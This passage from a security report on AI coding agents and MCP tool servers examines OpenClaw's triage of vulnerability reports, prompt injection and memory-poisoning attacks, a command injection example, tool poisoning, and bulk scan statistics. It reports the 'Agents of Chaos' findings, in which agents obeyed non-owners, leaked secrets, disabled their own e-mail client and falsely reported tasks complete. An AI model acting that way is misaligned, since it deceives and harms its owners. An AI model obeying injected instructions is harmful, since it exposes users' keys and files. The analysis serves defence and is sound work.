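The developers of Cursor and Codex fixed the flaws. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because the user must first trust a malicious repository or be deceived in some other way. This does make the flaws harder to exploit, but developers regularly open other people's repositories, often to decide whether they can trust them.

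The research did not include OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's diagram has the same gap, because F3 runs from the agent to its tools and no further. OpenClaw can mount folders from the user's machine in the sandbox, and programs outside the sandbox can read any file the agent writes in those folders. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had once allowed any mount, including the socket that controls Docker. An agent with access to that socket could start a new container with access to all the user's files. The project now blocks the socket and a list of sensitive system folders. The list does not cover ordinary project folders, which the agent needs to write to and the user's editor later loads instructions from.

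A complete diagram would show a flow crossing a trust boundary from the sandbox to each outside program that reads the agent's files. Reviewers could then find out which of those programs execute what they read and whether they have the same restrictions as the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program automatically, and recording which files came from the agent and which from the user.

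The invented repository agent from the previous section has this problem too. Its flow 5 ends when the harness writes edits to the repository, but a maintainer may later download those edits and open them in an editor on a laptop that holds the maintainer's credentials.

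## How OpenClaw judged 1,309 security reports

Maintainers also use a threat model to decide how to handle a reported defect, because the same behaviour can be a serious flaw or a normal feature depending on whom the software trusts. OpenClaw's maintainers have made that decision more than a thousand times since January 2026.

### The audit with 512 findings

In January, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, an automated tool called the Argus Security Platform filed a report on the project's public issue tracker. The report, issue 1796, listed 512 findings, eight of them rated critical. Argus had combined four scanners with an analysis by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Don’t get pinched*, by the security company Kaspersky, then treated every finding as a vulnerability, reporting that an audit had identified "a full 512 vulnerabilities".

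Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, replied on the issue that some items were "accurate but by design" and others "incorrect or overstated", and the issue was then closed. The GitHub user centminmod compared the claims with the source code for an independent guide, *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, and found that none of the eight critical findings was exploitable as described. The guide also quotes Steinberger's reply and draws on conflicting summaries by several AI models. Kimi K2.5 accepted all eight critical findings, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected them with references to the code.

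| Critical finding | centminmod's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens stored as plain text | True, by design | Only the user's account may read the file |
| No check against forged login responses | False | The code compares the returned value with the expected one |
| Client secret visible in the source code | True, standard practice | A program on the user's own machine cannot keep such a secret |
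| Two processes can renew a token at once | False | A lock covers both renewal and saving |
| Too few checks on file permissions | True, by design | The code sets strict permissions at every write |
| Path traversal in agent folders | False | The paths come from configuration, not from outside users |
| Webhook signature check can be skipped | True, but restricted | A developer must switch the check off explicitly |
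| Token expiry not checked properly | False | The code checks it at every use |

centminmod dismissed the other findings by category. The largest group was 255 matches from Gitleaks, which searches for leaked passwords and keys, and they were mostly test data and random identifiers. Another 20 were known vulnerabilities in other people's libraries, which centminmod called routine maintenance. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but nobody showed that all 504 lesser findings were harmless.

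### How context changed the results

The path traversal finding concerns the use of `../` in a file path to leave the intended folder. centminmod rejected it for two reasons: the code converts each path to its full form, and the path comes from the owner's configuration. The first reason is weak because converting a path to its full form does not keep it inside a folder. The second is sound as long as only the owner can edit the configuration. "Out of scope" would therefore be a more accurate label than "false positive", and the team should reopen the finding if outsiders ever gain a way to set that path.

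The plain-text tokens are harder to judge, because everyone agrees on the facts. OpenClaw's file permissions keep out other people with accounts on the same computer, and the command-line tools of GitHub and Google Cloud store tokens in a similar way. OpenClaw's threat model rates the theft of stored tokens as a high risk and recommends encryption. But both encryption and file permissions do little to stop commands that a misled agent runs as the user. By calling the storage "by design", OpenClaw therefore accepted a risk without naming an owner for it or setting a condition for reviewing it.

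An analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance recommends moving the credentials to the operating system's keychain. This would help, but Kaspersky describes malicious OpenClaw skills whose malware stole keychain data as well as ordinary files. OpenClaw's later documentation describes references that can replace credentials in configuration files. Users must opt in for each credential, and the agent can still read any plain-text copies left in files it can open.

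The finding about forged login responses was wrong, but the same code had a real defect. When a user logs in through Google, the program sends a random value called the state and checks that the same value comes back, so that an attacker cannot substitute a different login. It also keeps a secret called the verifier, which it needs to exchange Google's one-time code for an access token. centminmod correctly pointed to a line that checked the returned state. The defect was that OpenClaw used one value for both, so that line compared the state with the verifier.

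In April, OpenClaw (2026) published a high-severity advisory about this reuse. Google returned the state in a web address next to the one-time code, so anyone who captured the address had both things needed to obtain a token. Version 2026.4.2 separated the two values. A different login flow, for the AI provider Chutes, did have a faulty state check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28477* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A reviewer who rejects a finding settles only the reported claim, and the surrounding code may still deserve a closer look.

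In a second audit from January, published on Medium, Saad Khalid claimed to have found eight critical flaws. In *Second security audit (Medium article)*, centminmod again judged that none was exploitable as described. For example, Khalid reported that an attacker could use the log-reading command to open any file. But the command accepts only a position in the log and two size limits, and the file's location comes from the configuration, so an attacker can't use the command to choose which file to open. Another of his claims, about dangerous environment variables, was partly true, and the maintainers later blocked those variables.

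### What SECURITY.md demands

SECURITY.md is the file in which OpenClaw's maintainers explain how to report a vulnerability. In the middle of January, Clawdbot's *Security Policy* (2026) asked only for steps to reproduce the problem, its impact and, if possible, a proof of concept. The maintainers added a list of exclusions on 30 January, days after the Argus audit, and later a set of conditions that they call an acceptance gate. The expanded version, OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, asks reporters for:

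- the file, function and lines at fault in a current revision
- the version or commit that they tested
- a reproducible proof of concept against the latest code or release
- a demonstrated impact on one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries
- a scope check explaining why none of the exclusions applies.

If the report concerns an exposed password or key, the reporter must also prove that the password or key belongs to OpenClaw or gives access to its systems. The maintainers may close a report as "invalid" or "no-action" if it lacks these items.

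The fourth requirement decides most of the reports. OpenClaw's maintainers assume one trusted operator per installation, so anyone who can log in to the gateway has the owner's full authority. If two colleagues share a gateway and one reads the other's conversations, the maintainers regard this as expected behaviour, though it would be a serious breach in a commercial service with separate customer accounts. They advise people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

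The same assumption covers other parts of the system. The maintainers treat installed plugins as trusted code and regard approval prompts as protection against accidents, not hostile users. The policy also conflicts with the threat model, which lists session isolation as one of five trust boundaries. Under the policy, session identifiers only route messages and do not limit what a user may see. A researcher who demonstrated a leak between two users' sessions could cite the threat model and still have the report closed under the policy.

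Writing these assumptions down still helps honest reporters. Anthropic notes that a model's false vulnerability reports often come from wrong assumptions about which inputs are trusted rather than from misreading the code. One team found that 90% of the model's findings were exploitable where the threat model was well defined.

### The figures to April 2026

OpenClaw published a count of the reports it received through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The table separates the critical reports from the rest.

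| Severity | Reports | Published as advisories | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) |
| Other | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) |
| All | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) |

The remaining 28 reports were in neither group. Steinberger concluded that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. His examples include reports that an agent can run commands, or that someone who already has the access token can misuse it. He also describes reports arriving at fifteen a day, when each one used to mean stopping other work to reproduce and patch the problem.

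The 57% is not a false-positive rate, because the acceptance gate lets a maintainer close a report as invalid if the claim is false, the attack is out of scope, or the reporter left out the tested version. The policy also allows maintainers to close weaker duplicates of a report they have already accepted. These cases call for different responses, since an incomplete report may describe a real flaw and an out-of-scope attack may still harm users.

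The 87% may also be skewed because maintainers can change a report's severity before they publish it. If they accepted a report filed as critical but published it as high, it would no longer be among the 109, and the remaining critical reports would look worse as a group. OpenClaw's count does not separate the reporter's rating from the final one.

The maintainers are also judging reports against their own project, so they have an interest in keeping the list of vulnerabilities short. Researchers have an interest in making it longer (Steinberger calls each published vulnerability a "career trophy"). Outsiders can examine the 535 advisories, as Suwansathit and colleagues did with the first 470, but rejected reports normally stay private. An independent reviewer could test the maintainers' judgment by reading a random sample of the 746 and recording why each was closed.

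Maintainers of other projects face a similar number of reports. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer says he receives 20 to 40 a week, almost all written by AI. He accepted some that he should have challenged, so he now prefers to push back too hard. This saves time but makes him more likely to reject a report of a real flaw. AI authorship is a poor reason to reject a report. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, says that by its own count its researchers were credited on 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published advisories, including one of critical severity and nine of high severity.

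*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 advisories published by 15 May, 67 more than OpenClaw had counted two weeks earlier. Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had fallen significantly. This may be true despite the increase, because an advisory often appears some time after the report. The newer count covers only published advisories, so it can't be used to update the rejection rate.

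### The dispute over prompt injection

OpenClaw's threat model rates prompt injection in a message as a critical risk with the highest priority. Yet an early version of the project's policy excluded "Prompt injection attacks". The maintainers later narrowed the exclusion to attacks that do not get past a tool policy, a login check, a sandbox or another documented boundary.

The project has a good argument for treating the two documents differently. A threat belongs in the threat model even if there is no defect for an advisory to record, which may be the case when a model is misled. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to assume that outside text can manipulate the model, and they rely on the surrounding controls to limit the damage. They will accept a report about an injected instruction that gets a forbidden command past the approval list, because that is a defect in the list. If they accepted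 a report for every message that misled a model, researchers could keep filing them indefinitely, and no patch would put an end to them.

But an attack can do great harm without crossing any of these boundaries. Kaspersky describes a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, who sent an e-mail containing hidden instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw. When he asked the agent to check the mail, it handed over a private key from the computer. If the agent was permitted to read the key and send messages, no control failed. The policy would probably treat this as out of scope, even though the agent exposed the owner's key.

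Weak default settings make the gap wider. The threat model lists a Docker sandbox as a default protection for tools, but according to the policy, sandbox mode is off by default. The setting that chooses where commands run uses the sandbox if one is active and otherwise runs them directly on the user's machine. The policy excludes reports that describe only this behavior. An installation with few boundaries therefore produces few reportable vulnerabilities, even though an attacker can do more damage there.

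The agent can edit its memory files on a stranger's instructions, just as it can edit its settings. The maintainers nevertheless treat these files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them already has the owner's access. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested attacks through five kinds of file that OpenClaw-style agents rely on, including memory and skills, with 30 cases for each. On OpenClaw, average success rates exceeded 60% both for planting the hostile content and for triggering it later. NemoClaw, a version designed for greater security, averaged more than 50% on both measures. The attacks were constructed for testing, so these rates do not predict how often ordinary users will suffer one, but they are evidence against the assumption that only a trusted person can change the files.

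Exposure to the internet is also out of scope. The security company CertiK counted more than 135,000 exposed installations and judged that misconfiguration was often at least as great a risk as flaws in the code. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 were open to known attacks that let a stranger run commands. The counts differ too much to give a reliable total. Kaspersky describes one cause of exposure. By default, the gateway trusted connections from its own machine, so a badly configured web server in front of it could make every visitor look local. Jamieson O'Reilly, who gained access to exposed installations in January, now leads OpenClaw's security work.

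*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected security concerns from GitHub issues and Reddit because studies based on advisories or controlled tests often miss failures like these. The maintainers can reasonably keep these failures out of the advisory list, but they still need to record them elsewhere. An excluded report about prompt injection could become a threat model entry with an owner, a protection and a review date. Closing the report as "invalid" loses that information and makes a known risk look like the reporter's mistake.

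### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) sharpened the dispute in February with an experiment in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them e-mail accounts, lasting memory and shell access. Each agent shared a Discord server with its owner and, in some cases, with other agents and people. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail.

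The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. One agent was asked to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an e-mail, so it disabled its own e-mail client without checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The researchers also describe failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help send an e-mail under a false identity.

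Steinberger objects that the researchers switched off the guardrails and ran the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access and no sandbox, but presented the results as what ordinary users get. He adds that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also shares its access. He says the researchers later added a short acknowledgement about the guardrails.

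He is right about the shared chat server, which breaks the one-operator assumption, and administrator rights increased the possible damage. But the paper's February text already states that the agents had unrestricted shell access, no limits on tools and, in some cases, administrator rights. The lack of a sandbox matched OpenClaw's default. The experiment was safer than a normal installation in one respect, because each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from the personal files and saved logins that an agent on a home computer could reach.

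Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples, so their eleven cases cannot show how often such failures happen. A useful follow-up would repeat the attacks with the sandbox on and with separate agents and credentials for people who do not trust each other, as the maintainers recommend for groups. These settings should prevent some of the unauthorised access, but they would do little about an agent that tells its owner it has deleted a secret when the secret is still there.

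## Static analysis of the tool servers that agents call

Many of the disputes over OpenClaw's security reports depended on whether an outsider could control a particular input. For example, centminmod dismissed the path traversal finding partly because the path came from the owner's configuration. The answer is clearer for an MCP server, which offers an agent a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, so a reviewer applying the principle that Microsoft drew from its study of agent frameworks should assume that an attacker can choose every argument. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, make the same assumption and treat any program that calls the server as untrusted.

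MCP servers also suit static analysis because most are short and their flaws tend to follow the path from source to sink that scanners trace. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of about 925 lines of code in the servers it analysed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies 53 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 43 of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, and 27 of those were command injections, in which an attacker's text runs as an operating-system command. Forty of the 53 take effect when the model calls a tool, and the rest when the server registers its tools with the agent.

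### A command injection in a Semgrep wrapper

CVE-2026-7446 is a command injection flaw in mcp-server-semgrep, a server by the developer group VetCoders that lets an agent run Semgrep, a widely used static analysis scanner. The agent can use the server to scan a folder, write a new scanning rule, or filter, compare and export the results. VulDB's *VetCoders mcp-server-semgrep 1.0.0 Command Injection* (2026), a user report submitted on 14 April, describes this kind of flaw in six of the server's tools.

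In version 1.0.0, these tools took a path or part of a rule from the model. They checked only that the path began with the name of an allowed folder, and then pasted the text into a command for `child_process.exec`, a function that starts a shell. A simplified version looks like this:

```typescript
if (!scanPath.startsWith(ALLOWED_FOLDER)) throw new Error("Not allowed");
await exec(`semgrep scan --json --config ${config} ${scanPath}`);
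```

Suppose the allowed folder is `/work/app`, and a project's documentation tells the agent to scan `/work/app; whoami`. The model copies this text into the `path` argument, and it passes the check on the first line because it begins with `/work/app`. The shell runs the scan and then runs `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the name of the user's account. A real attacker would replace `whoami` with a command that sends the user's login keys to another machine, and that command would run with all the privileges of the server process.

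The check would be too weak even without the shell, because `/work/app-private` also begins with `/work/app`. An agent could use the tool to scan a neighbouring folder that the user never meant to share.

The project's guide for contributors told them to avoid command injection by passing parameters properly, according to *MCP Server Semgrep*, an entry in Glama's public directory of MCP servers. Code from an earlier stage of the project, also on Glama, put double quotation marks around any argument that contained a space, but left an argument with a semicolon and no space unquoted. Quoting every argument would not have been enough, since a shell also runs commands written as `$(...)` inside double quotation marks. The early tests that Glama reproduces covered relative paths, forbidden folders and `../`, but included no shell characters.

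Tightening only the path check would leave two ways to inject shell commands. The wrapper's documentation credits an older project, semgrep-mcp-server, as its inspiration, and Glama's *Semgrep MCP Server* contains that project's code. The older project's rule-writing tool places the model's search pattern between single quotation marks in an `echo` command. A single quotation mark in the pattern ends the quoted text, and the shell interprets whatever comes next. The export tool quotes scan results the same way, and those results include the names of scanned files, so a contributor could hide a command in a file name. The command would run if Semgrep reported a problem in that file and the agent exported the results, even if every argument from the model was harmless.

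GitLab's *CVE-2026-7446* (2026) lists version 1.0.1 as the fix and every earlier version as affected. In the repaired code on Glama's *scan_directory* page, the server calls `execFile`, which starts Semgrep without a shell, the same remedy as in the invented repository agent. The code also checks that the full path lies inside an allowed folder and rejects paths that contain shell characters. It accepts only absolute paths, so Semgrep cannot parse one as an option. In Glama's *export_results*, the repaired export tool reads and writes files directly, without an `echo` command.

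The repaired tools still carry some risk. The export tool can overwrite any file in the allowed folders, including source code and build settings. The scanning tool hides the user's Semgrep token in its log but sometimes passes it to Semgrep on the command line, where other programs on the same machine can often read it. Both problems are separate from the command injection, so retesting for that would not detect them.

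### Whether a scanner would have found it

As with the invented agent's test tool, a scanner would report the original flaw only if it treated the tool's arguments as sources. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains why many scanners miss these arguments. Static analysis tools find a program's entry points by recognising how common frameworks declare them, such as the web addresses in a Flask application. MCP servers register their tools in many styles and often send every call through one central function, so a scanner may not connect the model's arguments to the code that handles them. The scanner in *VIPER-MCP* (2026) treats the parameters of each tool's handler as sources. A second pass then identifies which tool each dangerous path belongs to, because an ordinary alert gives only a file and a location.

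Glama's *Security Code Review* documents a similar miss in another server, mac-shell-mcp. A reviewer found a command injection that the project's three automated checks, Trivy, Renovate and the free edition of Semgrep, had not caught. Renovate updates dependencies and Trivy mainly looks for known vulnerabilities and bad settings, so only Semgrep had a realistic chance of finding it. The review suggests either checking the text for shell characters or removing the shell. Removing the shell is better because a list of dangerous characters can be incomplete, as Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names was.

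An argument that is meant to be a number can also be dangerous. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* describes a server with a tool that looks up a running program by its process number. The developer inserted the value directly into a shell command, so a misled model could supply a command instead of a number. The advisory recommends `execFile`, but checking that the value was a whole number would also have stopped this attack.

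### What the large scans counted

Researchers have also scanned MCP servers in bulk. Three such studies are by Hasan and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro (*Hunt Them All*). The studies' headline percentages have very different denominators.

| Study | Collected | Headline share | Count behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, general vulnerabilities | 1,899 servers | 7.2% | 42 of 583 servers |
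| Hasan and colleagues, tool poisoning | 1,899 servers | 5.5% | 4 of 73 servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories | 86.0% | 191 of 222 repositories |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 19,077 repositories | 4.1% | 93 of 2,287 sampled findings |

Hasan and colleagues gathered 1,899 servers in early 2025 but dropped those with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which left 583. They scanned these with SonarQube, a general-purpose static analysis tool, which reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 servers (7.2%). The scan didn't cover the less-starred servers, so that rate may not hold for all 1,899, where it would give about 137 vulnerable servers.

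Half of the 42 servers had passwords or keys in their files. SonarQube's eight categories did not include command injection, which accounts for about half of the 53 known vulnerabilities described above. The 7.2% therefore probably reflects the limits of SonarQube's rules more than the safety of the servers. Two of the researchers checked by hand whether a sample of findings was categorized correctly, but nobody established how many of the findings an attacker could exploit.

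The tool poisoning figure comes from a much smaller test with mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP servers. Hasan and colleagues had to install and run each server with its own settings and credentials, so they drew a random sample of 83. They completed 73 scans, some only after the scanner's developers had fixed a fault. Four of the 73 were positive, which is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 13%. Four cases are too few to support their conclusion that tool poisoning is more common than exposed credentials, which they found in 3.6% of servers.

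Kumar and colleagues scanned 222 Python repositories with CodeQL and Joern, two tools that can trace data through a program, and ran a Cisco scanner on some of them. They matched each finding to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, and then to CAPEC, its catalogue of attack patterns. For example, a shell command built from strings belongs to a CWE type that CAPEC links to command injection attacks. They then scored each repository by combining the catalogues' general ratings for likelihood and severity with the number of times each weakness appears.

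This mapping gives a reviewer a useful list of attacks to consider, but the catalogue rates types of weakness, so a shell command gets the same rating whether its text comes from the model or from a constant in the code. The 86% is the share of repositories with at least one weakness worth examining, whether or not an attacker could break in. Kumar and colleagues also use the term "exploit chains" for weaknesses that often occur in the same repository, but in an actual chain an attacker must be able to use what one flaw provides to reach the next, as with the stolen gateway token in OpenClaw.

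Oliveira and Fiser used language models to look for vulnerabilities and then to filter the results:

1. An agent running Gemini reported 17,558 possible vulnerabilities.
2. The same model, with a more critical prompt, kept just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287, and an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 438.
4. They examined those 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

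The 4.1% is therefore a share of sampled findings, but Oliveira and Fiser multiply it by 19,000 repositories to estimate that there are about 770 vulnerabilities, or one in about 4% of repositories. Multiplying it by the 15,000 findings from which they drew the sample gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of affected repositories would be lower, since the 93 confirmed cases came from 68 repositories. The estimate of 610 could also be too low, because nobody examined the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent rejected. If that agent missed 40% of the real vulnerabilities, the worst case the researchers consider, the total would be about 1,000.

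The result depends even more on what the researchers counted as exploitable. They set aside more than half of the 438 findings as irrelevant in context. Some of these were clearly harmless, such as a flaw that let a caller change a database that the server already allowed callers to change. Others were in servers that run on the user's machine and communicate with another local program through standard input and output. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who could use that channel would already have access to the machine.

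An attacker whose text reaches the model doesn't need that access, because the model will pass the hostile argument to the server. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that attackers might exploit some of the findings they set aside, 17% of which involved running code. They describe an attacker who diverts the agent's requests to a malicious model, which then sends hostile arguments to a local server. The wrapper with CVE-2026-7446 normally runs as a local program, so a reviewer using their criteria could have set that flaw aside too.

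The result of a later audit from the same company also depended heavily on what counted as a security issue. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* (June 2026) reports security issues in 5,832 of 9,695 servers, or 60%. The researchers then excluded 3,573 servers whose only problem was a lack of authentication, which reduced the share to 23%. The remaining flagged servers had 476 command injections and 880 flaws that gave access to arbitrary files.

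The full population of servers is also hard to define. VirusTotal (2025) searched GitHub for keywords, then scored each project to separate real servers from those that merely mentioned MCP, and found 17,845 likely servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as abandoned or of low value. A percentage of all public servers gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server with thousands of users. A company would learn more from scanning the servers its own agents use.

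### Tool poisoning, permissions and combinations

Code scanners are useful for finding injection, path traversal and embedded secrets, which all leave recognisable traces in a program, but tool poisoning may leave none. In this attack, someone puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the agent's software adds the descriptions to the context when it connects to a server. For example, a currency converter's description could contain an instruction to read the user's cloud settings before each conversion and copy them into an optional field called `note`. The conversion function can be flawless, and an ordinary code scanner treats the description as text that never reaches a dangerous operation.

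Excessive permissions are also easy to miss, because the code may do exactly what its developer intended. Hasan and colleagues found a server for Apple's Notes app that required access to the user's entire disk, and another for the Godot game engine that approved sensitive operations automatically. mcp-scan flagged neither, because it reads the descriptions that a running server provides, not its source code.

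Risks that arise from combinations of tools are even harder to detect. One server might read private documents and another might post messages to a public website. Each is reasonable alone, but an agent connected to both can publish a private document on a stranger's instructions. The two servers may come from different developers, and the combination exists only in the user's settings, so no scan of either repository can find it. The reviewer has to list all the tools that one agent can use and look for a route from private data to the outside.

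Scanners made for MCP servers fill some of these gaps. mcp-scan looks for poisoned tool descriptions. Cisco's scanner combines text-matching rules, the company's own inspection service and a language model that assesses each tool. But harmless descriptions may also instruct the agent, for example to list a database's tables before querying it, so these scanners can mistake documentation for an attack. They can also miss attacks if the operator of a remote server changes a description after the scan.

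*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static part detected both of the Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not yet parse JavaScript properly. Its dynamic part, which runs the server and watches what it does, detected all nine. The test included no safe servers, so it does not show how often the dynamic part would raise false alarms. Given the JavaScript result, a team should check that the scanner can analyse a server's language before relying on a clean report.

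False alarms can take up most of a reviewer's time. *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found*, from getcommit.dev, describes how the vendor ran its own static scanner on 19 popular servers and read all 862 findings. Most were false positives, and the scanner had almost missed the real vulnerabilities. The test was small and the vendor is little known, but the vendor had no obvious reason to make its own product look worse.

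### From finding to work item

Before anyone can fix a defect that a scanner reports, an engineer has to add who can reach it, what they could damage and who will do the work. Suppose a company's developers use version 1.0.0 of the Semgrep wrapper on their laptops. The finished work item might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | The call to `exec` in the `scan_directory` tool, `src/index.ts`, version 1.0.0; five other tools have the same flaw |
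| Reachable input | The `path` argument, which the model may copy from a project file, bug report or web page |
| Boundary crossed | From the model's output to a shell on the laptop, outside the agent's sandbox |
| Asset exposed | Login keys, cloud credentials and source code that the developer's account can read |
| Severity | High, because a stranger's text can lead to commands with the developer's privileges |
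| Owner | The head of the developer tools team, with a due date |
| Required fix | Disable the server now, and upgrade every laptop to version 1.0.1 or later |
| Retest | Call all six tools with a harmless injected command, which must not run, then check that an ordinary scan still works |

The reachable input is the most important field. If the engineer cannot name one, the team needs to investigate before assigning a fix. The input may be a constant, in which case the team can close the finding as a false positive. The boundary and the asset come from the threat model, so a team without a threat model would have to work them out again for every finding.

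One work item can cover all six tools because they share a cause and one upgrade fixes them. The retest still has to call each tool, since a developer could fix five and miss the sixth. It should also include a rule with a quotation mark in its pattern, because the flaw affected more than paths.

The company should also search for copies of the vulnerable code. The older project that inspired the wrapper uses the same pattern under a different package name. A dependency scanner that matches package names against known vulnerabilities would flag the wrapper for CVE-2026-7446, but that entry would not lead it to the older project. The team could write a rule that flags any call to `exec` with a tool argument in the command, and run it on every MCP server the company uses.

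### Local tools and shared servers

The severity field is the hardest to copy from a public advisory. Advisories usually include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GitLab lists CVE-2026-7446 at 7.3 (high) under CVSS version 3.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-7446* (2026) lists it at 5.5 (medium) under version 4.0. Both scores are based on the assumptions that an attacker can reach the server over a network, needs no account or user action, and can have only a low impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

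Neither assumption fits a typical laptop. Under the instructions in Glama, Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, starts the wrapper as a local program. An attacker would normally have to wait until the user's agent read a hostile text, but could then run any command as that user. Under version 3.1, local access, a required user action and high impact give a score of 7.8. A shared server that accepts anyone's calls over the network would score 9.8 with the same impact. GitLab's 7.3 is close to the laptop score only because it overstates how easily an attacker can reach the server and understates the damage.

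The score for a laptop also leaves out the agent's other tools. If the agent can already run any shell command without approval, the wrapper's flaw gives an attacker little extra, and the team should restrict the shell first. The flaw matters much more if the agent's shell runs in a sandbox. Codex's sandbox, for example, does not cover tools from MCP servers, so a hostile argument could run a command on the laptop that the sandbox would have blocked in the agent's shell.

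On a shared server, one flaw can expose many people's data, especially if the server uses a single powerful account to act for all of them. If the server accepts calls from anyone, an attacker may be able to call its tools directly, without going through a model. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of the internet-facing servers it tested had no OAuth login (OAuth is a common standard for granting access). It also counted 687 tools that offered shell commands with no access controls. These tools are designed to run commands, so an attacker doesn't need an injection flaw to misuse them, and a scanner that looks only for injection might miss them.

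A server on a developer's laptop can be more urgent than a shared one, because the laptop may hold keys to several production systems, while a team can run a shared server in an isolated container with a single, narrowly limited credential. The team should therefore base the ranking on who can supply the argument and what the server's account can reach, and redo it when either changes. *Exposed by Design* found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared by the next measurement about three days later, so a list of shared servers can go out of date before the team finishes ranking them.

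## Whether to start from a threat model or a scanner report

A team needs a threat model to judge a scanner's findings, but it could also write the threat model first and use it to direct the search for defects. Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities in source code, works in that order. Other developers start with a scanner and use a language model to discard the scanner's false alarms.

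### How Codex Security works

OpenAI first offered the tool to a small group of customers in October 2025 under the name Aardvark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, and renamed it in March 2026. OpenAI's *FAQ* describes four stages:

1. A language model writes a threat model of the repository. It summarises the architecture and entry points, classifies the type of project and merges in details from specialised extraction steps.
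2. The agent searches the code and its history for likely vulnerabilities, with the threat model as context.
3. It tries to reproduce each likely vulnerability in an isolated container and saves the commands, output and test results as evidence.
4. It proposes a patch, which a person must review before anyone applies it.

OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends editing the threat model when findings miss the areas a team cares about. For the invented repository agent, the team might add that any stranger can write the issue text and that the test machine can read the deployment token. A mistake in the edit would affect later scans. OpenAI's tool can also refine the threat model when a user changes how critical a finding is rated. A hurried reviewer who downgrades a real flaw could therefore cause later scans to rank similar flaws too low.

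A failed reproduction doesn't prove that a finding is false. The project may not build in the container, or the attack may need a service that is missing there. OpenAI leaves such a finding marked as unvalidated, and the team should treat it as an open question.

### A redirect checked before decoding

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that the hardest vulnerabilities often occur where the code contains a security check that doesn't work. In its example, a web application checks an address it has received against a pattern of permitted ones, decodes it and then redirects the user's browser there. Decoding replaces codes with the characters they stand for, so `%2F` becomes a slash.

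Suppose the pattern permits only pages on the same site. An address must begin with a slash, and the next character must not be a slash or a backslash. An attacker could get past this check as follows:

| Step | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check | `/%2Fevil.example/login` | Passes, because the second character is `%` |
| Decode | `//evil.example/login` | The address now begins with two slashes |
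| Redirect | `//evil.example/login` | The browser opens `evil.example`, because two slashes introduce the name of another site |

The victim clicks a link to a trusted site and arrives at the attacker's copy of its login page.

A static analysis tool can trace the address from the request to the redirect, but its rules must also account for the check between them. The tool misses the flaw if its rules treat the check as adequate protection, but if they ignore the check, it also flags a correct version that decodes the address before checking it. OpenAI cites a vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2024-29041 in the web framework Express, where malformed addresses could get past common lists of permitted sites.

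Checking after decoding fixes the invented example as long as nothing decodes the address again. If a later step does, the attacker can send `%252F`, which decodes to `%2F` the first time and to a slash the second. A team that knows about this mistake could also write a scanner rule that flags any redirect where decoding follows the check, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

A language model can make the same mistake as a scanner. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) describes a vulnerability where validation let through addresses beginning with two slashes. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a basic prompt judged the code safe because it assumed from the variable name `pathname` that the variable could hold only a path on the same site. With a more detailed security prompt, the same model examined the patterns and found the flaw.

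### OpenAI's three reasons

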